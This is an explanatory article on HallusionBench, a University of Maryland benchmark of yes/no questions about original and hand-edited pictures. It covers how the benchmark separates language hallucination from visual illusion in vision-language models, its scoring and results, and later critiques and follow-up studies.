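# HallusionBench: the University of Maryland's test of hallucination in vision-language models

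## What is HallusionBench, and how is it built?

HallusionBench is a set of 1,129 yes/no questions, most of them about pictures, for testing vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Researchers at the University of Maryland, College Park, published it in stages between October 2023 and June 2024. It is meant to help diagnose why a model answers wrongly. A model can misread a picture, or it can answer from what it absorbed in training instead of from the picture, and one wrong answer seldom shows which happened. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HALLUSIONBENCH*, therefore ask a model the same question more than once, usually changing the picture by hand in between, and compare the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the strongest of the 15 models they tested, was right every time on fewer than a third of the questions.

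### How a vision-language model gets from a picture to an answer

Most vision-language models of that period joined two separately trained networks. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe three parts: a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers; a language model, which produces text; and a network connecting them. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text. They then align the two on captioned pictures, until the language model can produce a sensible caption for a picture it receives through the connecting network. Finally, they fine-tune the joined model on instructions and questions about particular images.

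The connector can be quite simple. Liu (2025), in *Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a dissertation by one of HallusionBench's two first authors, distinguishes two common designs. A projection, as in the open model LLaVA, maps the encoder's output into the numerical space in which the language model represents words. A query module, as in InstructBLIP, is a small network that first extracts a selection of visual features. Either way the picture reaches the language model as additional input next to the question, and the language model generates the answer piece by piece, as it would for text alone. (A few models, such as Fuyu-8B, do without a ready-made encoder and learn from patches of the image directly.)

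The language model, which writes the answer, learned most of what it contains from text. What it learned in training, as opposed to what the picture shows, is called its parametric memory. If the words of a question make one answer very likely, the model may give that answer even when the picture contradicts it. Liu gives the example of a red banana, which a model may still describe as yellow. The dissertation attributes this to the language model being much larger and stronger than the vision encoder. In one set-up that Liu tested, the encoder had 0.3 billion parameters and the language model had 7 billion. The encoder also loses detail, because many models shrink their input to 224 or 336 pixels a side, which is often too coarse for small print.

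### What earlier tests measured

When HallusionBench appeared, research on these errors dealt mostly with object hallucination, in which a model mentions things that are not in the picture. An older metric, CHAIR, counts such objects in a model's captions. Li and colleagues found it unstable. When they asked LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", the share of its captions containing a nonexistent object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

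Their replacement, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), drops captions and uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions name an object that is present and half an object that is absent. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the whole collection, or from the objects that most often appear alongside what is in the picture. In the last case, a picture of a table without chairs would lead to a question about chairs. Even when the absent objects were chosen at random, LLaVA answered "yes" about 95% of the time and was right on 54% of the questions, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. This tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question is called yes bias, and any test made of yes/no questions has to account for it.

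*RePOPE* (2025) describes POPE as a standard benchmark but shows that the underlying photographs are mislabelled often enough to change how models rank. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses POPE.

But POPE is narrow by design. It has no charts, maps or sequences of pictures, and Li and colleagues left the number, attributes and positions of objects for future work. It also gives only indirect evidence about what causes a model's errors. If a model fails more often on objects that usually accompany what is in the picture, learned associations are probably part of the cause, and Li and colleagues did find that models tend to invent common objects. But an average pattern doesn't show what caused any single error. A model that wrongly answers "yes" when asked about a chair may have filled one in because dining tables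 usually have them, or its encoder may have mistaken a stool for one.

### Authors, versions and funding

HallusionBench began as a much smaller study. In October 2023, seven authors posted a report on how GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 handled about 200 question-answer pairs. According to the update log on the dataset's page (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the report came out on 24 October, and a first public set of 254 questions on 69 pictures followed three days later. The full paper, with a larger dataset, came out on 28 November. The final version, presented in June 2024 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, has 1,129 questions and 346 pictures. The team took 165 of the pictures from the internet, and the other 181 are edited versions.

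The CVPR paper has twelve authors, all at Maryland. Tianrui Guan and Fuxiao Liu share first authorship. Furong Huang is listed ninth and Tianyi Zhou last, a position that in this field usually goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work.

Much of the funding came from the US military. Guan and colleagues acknowledge support from a US Army cooperative agreement, the Army Research Office and SemaFor, a programme of the Pentagon research agency DARPA. Zhou received a research gift from Adobe. Huang and another co-author, Xiaoyu Liu, received support from the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, a second DARPA programme called GARD, Adobe, Capital One and JP Morgan.

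TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, is not on that list. It is a Maryland-led coalition of four academic institutions. Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI* dates the coalition to May 2023, five months before the first HallusionBench report. TRAILS is connected to the benchmark through Huang, who is one of its researchers, but there is no evidence that the institute funded or ran the project. The news items about Huang that TRAILS has collected do not mention the benchmark.

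### Language hallucination and visual illusion

The name "hallusion" blends "hallucination" and "illusion", after the two kinds of failure the benchmark is meant to separate.

HallusionBench defines language hallucination as perceptions "formed without relevant visual input": the model makes false assumptions about the picture based on its parametric memory. It defines visual illusion as "the misinterpretation of accurate visual information": the picture contains what the model needs, but the model fails to recognise it or reasons about it wrongly.

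The second term invites confusion, because HallusionBench also contains many optical illusions, the drawings that fool people. A visual illusion in the authors' sense is a model's error and can happen with a plain bar chart. Conversely, a model can fail on an optical illusion through language hallucination. An appendix to the preprint, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), *HALLUSIONBENCH*, has a good case of this. The Chubb illusion is a figure in which two identical patches look different because of the patterns around them. Asked whether the patches were identical, GPT-4V answered yes and explained the effect correctly. The researchers then enlarged one patch, so that the right answer became no, and GPT-4V gave the same answer with much the same explanation. They count this as language hallucination. (The question mentions the Chubb illusion by name, which can only have encouraged the textbook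 reply.)

One example of visual illusion involves a chart of gold, silverware and jewellery imports. Without the chart, GPT-4V declined to confirm that Hong Kong was the largest importer. With the chart, it answered that Hong Kong was the largest, although the chart plainly showed that Switzerland was. Because the model had no firm prior answer, Guan and colleagues attributed the error to misreading the chart.

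### Two types of question

The benchmark also has two types of question, which do not correspond one-to-one with the two failures. A visual-dependent question has no definite answer without a picture. The paper's example is "Is the right orange circle the same size as the left orange circle?" A model might answer a visual-supplement question from memory, and the picture adds to what is remembered or contradicts it. The paper's example is "Is New Mexico state larger than Texas state?" Basic knowledge of American geography gives the answer no, but the researchers also ask the question about a map on which they have swapped the two states, where the answer is yes.

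Relying on memory can produce wrong answers to either type of question. One visual-dependent question asks whether an advertisement shows "Beijing Roast Duck". Answering it requires seeing the advertisement, but GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 both kept answering yes after the researchers changed the place name on it. Some visual-supplement questions, such as which year Britain exported the most bread and biscuits, are so obscure that a model may have nothing useful in memory.

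According to the dataset's page, when a visual-supplement question comes with a picture, the answer must follow the picture, even if the picture is false. That is fair when the question includes a phrase like "on the map", as the New Mexico question does in its second form, but other questions include no such phrase. One asks whether China has the largest population in the world, followed by India and then the USA, and comes with a doctored chart that puts the United Kingdom first. The expected answer is no. A model that answered about the real world would be marked wrong, though a sensible person might sometimes do the same.

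### Control pairs and edited pictures

HallusionBench differs from POPE in using control pairs, in which a model answers the same question under two conditions. A visual-dependent question is asked first with an original picture and then with an edited one. A visual-supplement question is asked first without a picture and then with one, either original or edited. The first answer gives some idea of what the model can produce from memory, and the second shows whether its answer changes when the evidence changes.

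Guan and colleagues count 455 control pairs, which equals the 277 visual-dependent questions asked with original pictures plus the 178 visual-supplement questions asked without a picture. Each of these questions is then asked again, sometimes more than once, so a "pair" can include more than two versions. Most visual-supplement questions are asked with no picture, with the original picture and with an edited one. A few original pictures have several edited versions.

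The researchers edited pictures in six ways: flipping them, reversing the order of a sequence, masking part of the image, and changing characters, objects or colours. Changing characters includes altering digits, such as turning the 3.1415 at the start of pi into 3.1615. Changing objects includes enlarging the orange circle and, in a drawing of the monk Xuanzang from the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, replacing one of his three disciples with a girl. Four frames of Homer Simpson backing into a hedge, when reversed, show him coming out. Most of these edits reverse the right answer, but some leave it unchanged. Rotating a chart of countries by land area, for example, tests only whether the model can still read the chart. Occasionally the second picture is not an edit. The Air Jordan logo, for example, is paired with the real logo of Qiaodan, a Chinese company.

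Each picture also comes with several related questions. For the orange circles, a model has to answer separately whether the right one is the same size as the left, larger, or smaller. Only one of these can be true, so a model that answers "yes" to all three contradicts itself.

Guan and colleagues describe HallusionBench as the first benchmark to build such control groups by editing images by hand. Their comparison table lists one other test with control pairs, Bingo, which has 370 questions on 308 images. HallusionBench is therefore new more for its systematic editing than for its use of pairs.

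### What the questions are about

The 1,129 questions divide into 591 visual-dependent and 538 visual-supplement ones. The count treats the same question under two conditions as two questions.

| Type | Topic | No picture | Original picture | Edited picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-dependent | Optical illusions | – | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| | Mathematics and geometry | – | 54 | 54 | 108 |
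| | Video (sequences of pictures) | – | 69 | 101 | 170 |
| | Posters | – | 43 | 46 | 89 |
| | Others, such as logos and cartoons | – | 39 | 41 | 80 |
| Visual-supplement | Charts | 76 | 68 | 62 | 206 |
| | Tables | 43 | 43 | 69 | 155 |
| | Maps | 32 | 32 | 32 | 96 |
| | Text in pictures | 27 | 27 | 27 | 81 |
| All | | 178 | 447 | 504 | 1,129 |

Edited pictures account for 45% of the questions, so a model that does well only on familiar images cannot score highly overall. HallusionBench reports an average of 3.26 questions per picture, which is all 1,129 questions divided by 346 pictures. But 178 of those questions have no picture, and without them the average is about 2.75.

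Human experts chose every picture and wrote every question, which is why the benchmark is varied but fairly small. POPE has 3,000 questions because a template can generate them from existing labels, but that method can't produce a swapped map or a doctored medal table. As a result, some topics in HallusionBench have few questions. The 81 questions about text in pictures are 27 questions under three conditions, so within any one condition a single answer changes a model's score by almost four percentage points.

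## How does it tell the two failures apart, and what did it find?

A model gives 1,129 replies when tested on HallusionBench. The researchers score the replies for accuracy, check them for guessing and a bias toward answering yes, and then sort the errors into language hallucination, visual illusion and a mixed class.

### Three accuracies

Let b(I, q) be 1 if a model's answer to question q about picture I counts as correct, and 0 otherwise. If a question has no picture, I is an empty picture. Guan and colleagues use b to define three scores. The last column gives GPT-4V's results as graded by people, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

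| Score | Formula | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| All accuracy (aAcc) | sum of b(I, q) over all answers ÷ 1,129 | 763 answers, 67.58% |
| Figure accuracy (fAcc) | number of pictures I with b(I, q) = 1 for every q ÷ 346 | 153 pictures, 44.22% |
| Question-pair accuracy (qAcc) | number of questions q with b(I, q) = 1 for every I ÷ 455 | 143 questions, 31.42% |

GPT-4V got two answers in three right but fewer than one question in three, because a question counts as right only if every version of it is answered correctly. Guessing by coin toss would get only a quarter of questions with two versions right, and an eighth of those with three.

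The value of b also depends on how the researchers treat "I don't know". They count an uncertain answer as wrong when the model has a picture, but as correct when it doesn't, because they want to measure hallucination rather than breadth of knowledge. So when GPT-4V was given no chart and declined to confirm that Hong Kong was the largest importer of gold and jewellery, it earned a point.

### Grading by GPT-4

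Models reply in sentences, so Guan and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the replies without seeing the images. They prompted it to imagine being "an intelligent teacher" and gave it the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, which it marked "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear". Its grades varied between runs even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, so the researchers ran it three times and averaged the scores.

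To check GPT-4's grading, Guan and colleagues also graded GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 by hand. GPT-4 gave GPT-4V a slightly lower question-pair accuracy than the human graders did, 28.79% against 31.42%, or 131 questions against 143. It gave LLaVA-1.5 a slightly higher one, 10.55% against 9.45%. They call the difference negligible, which is fair for separating GPT-4V from the rest, but many of the other models are only a point or two apart, so the choice of grader could reorder them. The well-known 31.42% is a human grade, while most models have only a grade from GPT-4, so the 28.79% is the GPT-4V score to compare with theirs.

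### Yes bias and consistency

Two numbers measure yes bias. The yes percentage difference is the number of times a model answers "yes" minus the number of times "yes" is correct, divided by the total number of questions, 1,129. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. The false positive ratio is the share of a model's wrong answers that were "yes", ideally about 0.5.

Under human grading, GPT-4V had a yes-percentage difference of 0.066 and a false-positive ratio of 0.60, close to the 0.08 and 0.57 that random answers produced. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.27 and 0.76, which means it gave roughly 300 more "yes" answers than it should have, and three-quarters of its errors were a wrong "yes".

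In the consistency test, Guan and colleagues call a model inconsistent if it gets only some of the questions about a picture right. GPT-4V got every question right on 153 pictures, some right on 113 and none right on 80.

The consistency label doesn't always show whether a model contradicted itself. Some questions about the same picture are logically unrelated, such as whether Tencent and Sony were the top two companies by video-game revenue and whether Apple earned more than Google. A model can get one right and the other wrong without contradicting itself. A model that gets all three questions about the original orange circles wrong counts as consistently wrong, even though it has said that the right circle is both larger and smaller than the left.

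### The decision tree

The researchers classify an error by applying a decision tree to the two answers in a control pair. The tree branches on whether each answer was right, wrong or uncertain, and in some cases on whether the two answers were the same.

| Question type | First answer | Second answer | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-dependent (original picture, then edited) | Wrong or uncertain | Any | Visual illusion |
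| | Right | Uncertain | Visual illusion |
| | Right | Wrong, same as first | Language hallucination |
| | Right | Wrong, different from first | Visual illusion |
| Visual-supplement (no picture, then a picture) | Uncertain | Wrong or uncertain | Visual illusion |
| | Right | Uncertain | Visual illusion |
| | Right | Wrong, picture unedited | Visual illusion |
| | Right | Wrong, picture edited, same as first | Language hallucination |
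| | Right | Wrong, picture edited, different from first | Visual illusion |
| | Wrong | Right | Language hallucination |
| | Wrong | Wrong, same as first | Language hallucination |
| | Wrong | Wrong, different from first | Mixed |

In the visual-supplement half, a definite wrong answer given without a picture counts as language hallucination, because the model had no picture to misread. If the model was right or properly uncertain without a picture but goes wrong when shown an unedited chart, the error came from misreading the chart. If it was right without a picture and gives the same answer when shown one that contradicts it, the researchers conclude that the model relied on memory instead of the picture.

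The Chubb illusion is an example from the visual-dependent half. GPT-4V answered "yes" for both the original image and the edited version, though "yes" was right only for the original. The decision tree classifies this as language hallucination because the answer didn't change.

The other two cases come from a question about whether Delaware is farther north than Arizona, Oklahoma and North Carolina. Without a map, GPT-4V correctly answered yes. The researchers then showed it a map with Delaware and Arizona swapped, which put Arizona farthest north, and GPT-4V again answered yes. Guan and colleagues class this as language hallucination too, because GPT-4V had evidently learned the real geography and did not follow the map.

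LLaVA-1.5 failed differently on the same question. Without a map it answered no, saying that North Carolina was farther north. With the altered map it answered yes. Both answers were wrong, and they differed, so the case is classed as mixed. The researchers attribute the errors to poor knowledge of American geography and a misreading of the map. That may be right, but the model has such a strong bias toward answering yes that the bias could equally explain the second answer.

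### Results for the models of 2023–24

The table gives GPT-4's grades for all 15 models, in order of question-pair accuracy. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models perform. The last three columns divide each model's errors by diagnosis. All figures are percentages except the yes difference.

| Model | Question pairs | All answers | Easy | Hard | Yes difference | Language hallucination | Visual illusion | Mixed |
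|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 28.79 | 65.28 | 75.60 | 37.67 | 0.058 | 22.19 | 45.66 | 32.14 |
| Claude 3 | 21.76 | 56.86 | 55.16 | 41.40 | 0.063 | 19.10 | 59.14 | 21.77 |
| *Random answers* | 15.60 | 45.96 | 39.12 | 39.06 | 0.08 | – | – | – |
| BLIP2-T5 | 15.16 | 48.09 | 45.49 | 43.49 | 0.08 | 41.64 | 40.44 | 17.92 |
| mPLUG-Owl-v2 | 13.85 | 47.30 | 44.84 | 39.07 | 0.25 | 28.24 | 50.42 | 21.34 |
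| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.55 | 46.94 | 49.67 | 29.77 | 0.26 | 26.71 | 51.09 | 22.20 |
| MiniGPT5 | 10.55 | 40.30 | 36.04 | 28.37 | 0.28 | 10.09 | 73.44 | 16.47 |
| InstructBLIP | 9.45 | 45.26 | 35.60 | 45.12 | −0.13 | 29.29 | 54.53 | 16.18 |
| mPLUG-Owl-v1 | 9.45 | 43.93 | 39.34 | 29.77 | 0.32 | 3.95 | 78.36 | 17.69 |
| MiniGPT4 | 8.79 | 35.78 | 31.87 | 27.67 | 0.19 | 23.59 | 56.55 | 19.86 |
| LRV-Instruction | 8.79 | 42.78 | 39.78 | 27.44 | 0.26 | 4.49 | 76.47 | 19.04 |
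| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.69 | 36.85 | 35.60 | 30.23 | −0.02 | 25.95 | 49.37 | 24.68 |
| Open-Flamingo | 6.37 | 38.44 | 39.56 | 27.21 | 0.33 | 30.07 | 48.06 | 21.87 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.93 | 39.15 | 31.43 | 24.88 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 88.06 | 11.06 |
| GIT | 5.27 | 34.37 | 26.81 | 31.86 | 0.04 | 30.90 | 58.30 | 10.80 |
| BLIP2 | 5.05 | 40.48 | 33.85 | 40.70 | 0.18 | 39.14 | 43.45 | 17.41 |

Thirteen of the 15 models did worse on question pairs than random answers. Most edits reverse the correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer to both versions gets one of them wrong, whereas random answers differ between versions half the time.

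On human grading, GPT-4V scored 79.56% on "easy" questions and 38.37% on "hard" ones. The paper describes the hard questions as those about edited pictures, but on the dataset's page, Guan and colleagues count a visual-supplement question as easy when it has no picture and hard when it has any picture, edited or not. The gap between the scores may therefore not be due to editing alone.

The easy score probably counts a question as correct only if the model gets every easy version of it right, and the hard score does the same for hard versions. The scores can't be simple percentages of correct answers, because random answers scored about 39% on both easy and hard questions but 46% overall, and an average can't be higher than all of its parts. GPT-4V did much worse on the hard questions, but the 41-point gap doesn't show how many more individual answers it got wrong.

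Its hard score was slightly below the random one. Claude 3 and four open models had higher hard scores. InstructBLIP had the highest and was also the only model with a marked tendency to answer "no".

GPT-4V had particular trouble with optical illusions, mathematics and sequences of pictures. The supplement shows five sequences in both their original and reversed order, including a blue car parking between two yellow ones, a plug going into a socket and a baby putting on clothes. GPT-4V described each sequence correctly in its original order but gave the same answer when the order was reversed. Guan and colleagues conclude that models of that period lacked "true temporal reasoning ability".

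Under human grading, 80 of GPT-4V's 366 wrong answers (21.86%) were language hallucination, 169 (46.17%) were visual illusion and 117 (31.97%) were mixed.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

According to the abstract, every model except GPT-4V scores below 16% on question pairs, but Claude 3 scores 21.76%. The claim seems to be left over from the preprint, for which Guan and colleagues tested 14 models, not including Claude 3. It was true of those models. The CVPR version raised the number of models to 15 but kept the rest of the claim.

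Two other passages are wrong. The text reports that BLIP2-T5 and mPLUG-Owl-v2 beat random answers on all three accuracies, but both score slightly below random on question pairs. It also cites LLaVA-1.5's "low" yes percentage difference and false positive ratio as evidence that the model tends to answer yes. Low values would be evidence against that, but the values in the table are high and do support the conclusion.

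The explanation for yes bias is weaker. Guan and colleagues suggest that the biased models may not have been trained on a balance of positive and negative instructions. But LRV-Instruction, which was trained on such a balance, has a yes difference of 0.26, the same as LLaVA-1.5.

A larger discrepancy concerns the main diagnosis. The short report of October 2023 attributed to memory over 90% of the errors it analysed in cases where the models had prior knowledge. In the final tables, visual illusion is the largest class of error for GPT-4V and every other model except BLIP2-T5. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the early one covers only questions the models already knew something about, in a much smaller set. But the idea that HallusionBench proved vision-language models mostly ignore pictures in favour of memory comes from the early report. The final paper dropped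 the 90% figure, though it still concludes that models with prior knowledge "usually suffer from Language Hallucination".

### Assumptions in the diagnosis

The final split is not solid evidence for the opposite view either, because it depends on how the decision tree classifies errors. Guan and colleagues write only that a wrong answer to a visual-dependent question about an original picture "could be" visual illusion, but the tree always classifies it that way, whatever the cause.

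One of the paper's own examples shows the problem. Three arcs have the same diameter but look as if they don't. When asked whether the diameters were the same, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered no. The researchers then changed the arcs so that the diameters did differ, and LLaVA-1.5 answered no again, in almost the same words. Elsewhere in the decision tree, giving the same answer after the picture changes counts as a sign that the model is relying on memory. Here the diagnosis is visual illusion, because the first answer happened to be wrong.

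The opposite assumption, that a repeated answer comes from memory, is also doubtful. GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 both answered "yes" to both versions of the Chubb illusion, so they get the same diagnosis. But GPT-4V gave the textbook explanation both times, while LLaVA-1.5 only confirmed that the patches were identical. LLaVA-1.5 may have remembered the illusion or just answered yes, as it usually did.

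A model may also repeat its answer because it never noticed the edit. For example, GPT-4V answered correctly for the original sequence and gave the same answer for the reversed one, which the decision tree classifies as language hallucination. But GPT-4V had no prior knowledge of whether this particular blue car was arriving or leaving, and Guan and colleagues attribute these failures to an inability to tell the two orders apart. That is much closer to their definition of visual illusion.

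For many pairs, the tree's diagnosis is almost fixed in advance. If an edit reverses the correct answer, a model that is right before the edit and wrong after it must have given the same "yes" or "no" twice. The branch for different answers is then possible only if the graders look beyond that one word, as they sometimes did. In one case, GPT-4V correctly answered that a shortened vertical line was no longer the same length as a horizontal one, but added that it appeared longer. Because of that remark, the researchers marked the reply wrong and classed it as visual illusion.

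Guan and colleagues partly address this problem. They deliberately put the test for yes bias first, consistency second and the diagnosis last, and warn that a later test is less informative if a model fails an earlier one. They write that for a model with a very strong bias, "no further analysis is necessary". This answers the problem reasonably well for GPT-4V, whose yes bias was about the same as that of random answers, so a habit of answering yes probably explains few of its repeated answers. But by the same rule, the diagnoses of LLaVA-1.5 and Open-Flamingo deserve little weight. The paper sets no cut-off for bias and prints their diagnoses next to GPT-4V's. The order of the tests also doesn't help with unnoticed edits, because a model with no yes bias can still fail to see that a circle has grown.

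## How is it used now, and does its diagnosis hold up?

HallusionBench is still widely used, but mostly to score models rather than to diagnose their errors. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source toolkit that can run more than 450 models on more than 330 benchmarks. HallusionBench is one of only eight benchmarks used in the toolkit's main public ranking, the OpenVLM Leaderboard. Stanford's AIMS lab hosts 253 models' answers to individual HallusionBench questions, taken from the toolkit's records. Other researchers use part of the set. For instance, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) combines 200 HallusionBench cases with 200 new ones made with AutoHallusion, a later Maryland method.

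### What the toolkits leave out

The version on OpenCompass' *OpenVLM Leaderboard* skips every question that has no picture, according to the leaderboard's notes. This removes 178 of the paper's 1,129 questions and leaves 951. EvalScope, another toolkit, uses the same 951 by default.

The missing questions show what a model would answer from memory, and without those answers the decision tree is much less useful for explaining a wrong answer about a chart. The toolkits don't attempt the diagnosis anyway and report only the three accuracies. Some question pairs also become easier to get right. By the paper's counts, at least 11 of the 76 chart questions no longer have two versions, so one right answer can earn credit for a whole "pair".

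The toolkits also grade more leniently. Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare a model's whole reply with a reference answer. OpenCompass searches the reply for a yes or no and uses a language model only if it finds neither. EvalScope instructs models to answer without an explanation. GPT-4V's reply about the shortened line, which the Maryland graders marked wrong for an added remark, would probably pass on the leaderboard.

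### Current scores

The leaderboard gives each model one HallusionBench score. OpenCompass defines the three accuracies in its notes but doesn't explain how it combines them. The score is probably their average. Wizwand's *Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation on HallBench*, a collection of published results, matches the leaderboard's scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and gives the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B a score of 50. Wizwand's *Hallucination Evaluation on Hallusion* gives that same model 69.5. GPT-4V's original results have almost the same gap between the 67.6% of all answers it got right under human grading and the 47.7% average of its three accuracies.

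If so, GPT-5's 65.2 should be compared with GPT-4V's score of about 48 rather than the better-known 31.42. The comparison is still rough, because the older score includes the questions without pictures and was graded more strictly.

| Model | Score | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | about 48 | 2023–24 | Average of the human-graded accuracies in Guan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1 | September 2025 | Duan and colleagues |
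| GPT-5 | 65.2 | September 2025 | Duan and colleagues |
| SenseNova-V6-Pro | 67.1 | September 2025 | Duan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.4 | April 2026 | Wizwand |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.0 | April 2026 | Wizwand |

The 2026 rows come from Wizwand's *Multimodal Hallucination Assessment on HallusionBench*. The best score rose by about 19 points in just under two years, then by another three in the next seven months. Progress seems to have slowed, though the later figures are less reliable. LLM Stats' *Hallusion Bench* also ranks Qwen3.5-27B first, but all 16 of its scores are self-reported and for models from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen has since released a 3.8 series, and none of these lists has a score for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the true record may be higher.

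Small differences in these lists mean little. For a model that gets 75% of 951 questions right, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, and it is larger for pairs because there are fewer of them. That may be why bigger models don't reliably score higher. Qwen3-VL-32B scores slightly above a 235-billion-parameter model in the same family, and the three-billion-parameter BlueLM-2.6-3B comes within about two points of GPT-5.

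Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* that, on average across 18 benchmarks including HallusionBench, a random half of the questions was enough to rank models in nearly the same order as the full set. Predicting the models' scores took more than 90% of the questions. The leaderboard keeps 84% of HallusionBench, and the questions it drops are far from a random sample, so its rankings are probably more reliable than any comparison of its scores with those in the HallusionBench paper.

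Research papers report results in still other ways. *DreamRealm* (2026) reports the share of all 1,129 questions that a model answers correctly, as graded by a Qwen model. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) instead reports separate accuracies for figures, question pairs, easy questions and hard questions. A reader who sees a HallusionBench score of 70 in a paper has to check which measure it refers to.

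It is also unclear how far scores can rise above 70, because there seems to be no published human score and no audit of the test's labels. Audits of other benchmarks have found many faulty examples. *DatBench* (2026) covers 33 other datasets, and its developers discarded up to 42% of the examples in one of them as mislabelled, ambiguous or too blurred to judge. *DASH* (2025) reports many label errors in POPE. At least a few of HallusionBench's answers are debatable, such as the one that depends on trusting a doctored population chart. Its questions have also been public since October 2023, so newer models may have trained on them, and nobody appears to have measured how much that raises their scores.

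### Memory or a missed edit?

The Maryland diagnosis rests on cases where a model gives the same answer before and after an edit. The most direct test of that idea so far is VI-Probe, introduced in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026). It is built from 27 optical illusions, of which eleven concern size, seven colour and nine orientation. Two of them, the Chubb illusion and the orange circles (the Ebbinghaus illusion), also appear in HallusionBench.

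In the classic Ebbinghaus drawing, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Sun and colleagues edited the drawing so that the two central circles do differ in size, with the difference increasing over ten steps. They also made a matched control for each picture by removing the surrounding circles. HallusionBench has no such controls. A model may recognise the full drawing and recall that the central circles are the same size. The control contains no illusion to recall, so if the model still misses the difference there, memory of the illusion is not the reason.

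They also asked each question two ways, whether the targets were the same and whether they were different, and gave credit only if both answers were right. A model that always answers yes therefore scores zero. The table shows results for five of the 15 models, in percentages except for the ratio.

| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, edited | Control, original | Control, edited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
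| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52 | 20.90 | 92.07 | 50.17 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.17 | 17.83 | 91.72 | 23.83 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 |

The ratio is the change in accuracy on the illusions divided by the change on the controls. GPT-5's accuracy fell 87.27 points on the illusions and 44.31 on the controls, a ratio of 1.97. The same kind of edit therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much when the picture looked like a famous illusion. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's memory of the illusions overrode the visual input.

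They reach a different conclusion about the Qwen models, all of which have ratios below 1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got only 24% of the edited controls right, so it often failed to see a plain difference in size, colour or angle, and an illusion couldn't make its results much worse. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, also had trouble with the questions themselves. In a wider test, it gave the same yes-or-no answer to a question and its opposite 47% of the time.

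Claude Opus 4.1 lost about 40 points with or without the illusion. Sun and colleagues interpret this as competition between perception and memory, partly because Claude's accuracy on edited illusions varied with the strength of the edit, from 22% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed between 0% and 5%. Equal losses alone don't establish this, because we would also expect them from a model that misses many edits and is little affected by the illusion.

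The results by edit strength are also weak support. GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from 70% to 25% as the edits grew stronger, although a bigger difference should be easier to see. The paper also puts OpenAI's leading models at 45–55% on illusions with half-strength edits, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 0–5% for GPT-5 at every edit strength.

The ratio also doesn't show whether a model did better on the originals or the edited versions. On the size illusions, the older GPT-4o mini scored 20% on the originals and 67% on the edited versions, the reverse of what reliance on memory should produce. Yet its ratio is 1.15, close to GPT-5 Mini's 1.24.

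A simpler experiment gives better evidence that a model can answer from memory. Sun and colleagues removed the things to be compared and left only the pattern that causes the illusion. The Müller-Lyer pictures had arrowheads but no lines, and the Ebbinghaus pictures had the surrounding circles but not the central ones. GPT-5 still gave the textbook answer every time for both illusions. No Claude or Qwen model ever gave that answer on the Ebbinghaus pictures.

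Sun and colleagues also told models to disregard what they knew and judge only by the picture. On the size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on edited pictures from 2% to 66%, which they take as proof that it could already see the change. But its accuracy on the originals fell from 98% to 14%. A model that switched its usual answer from "same" to "different" would produce much the same pattern, so the instruction may have changed GPT-5's default answer without making it look more carefully. On the controls, the same instruction left accuracy on the originals at 100% and raised accuracy on edited pictures from 60% to 65%.

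### What this changes in the Maryland diagnosis

VI-Probe confirms part of the Maryland account. Guan and colleagues attributed GPT-4V's error on the edited Chubb illusion to memory. Two years later, GPT-5 made the same kind of error on a much larger set of illusions. VI-Probe's controls and empty patterns support the memory explanation far more strongly than a repeated answer alone could.

The controls also show a fault in the decision tree. GPT-5 got almost all the original controls right but failed nearly half of the edited ones, even though they contained no illusion for it to remember. The tree would class many of those failures as language hallucination, because the model answered correctly before the edit and gave the same answer afterwards. So some of what HallusionBench counts as reliance on memory is probably failure to notice the edit. Given the Qwen and Claude results, it is doubtful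 that one explanation fits all models.

This correction applies most clearly to optical illusions, which account for 144 of HallusionBench's 1,129 questions. Training data probably includes many explanations of the Ebbinghaus illusion and few or none of a particular trade chart. The share of errors that come from memory rather than from misreading the image could therefore be quite different for charts, tables and maps, which VI-Probe doesn't include.

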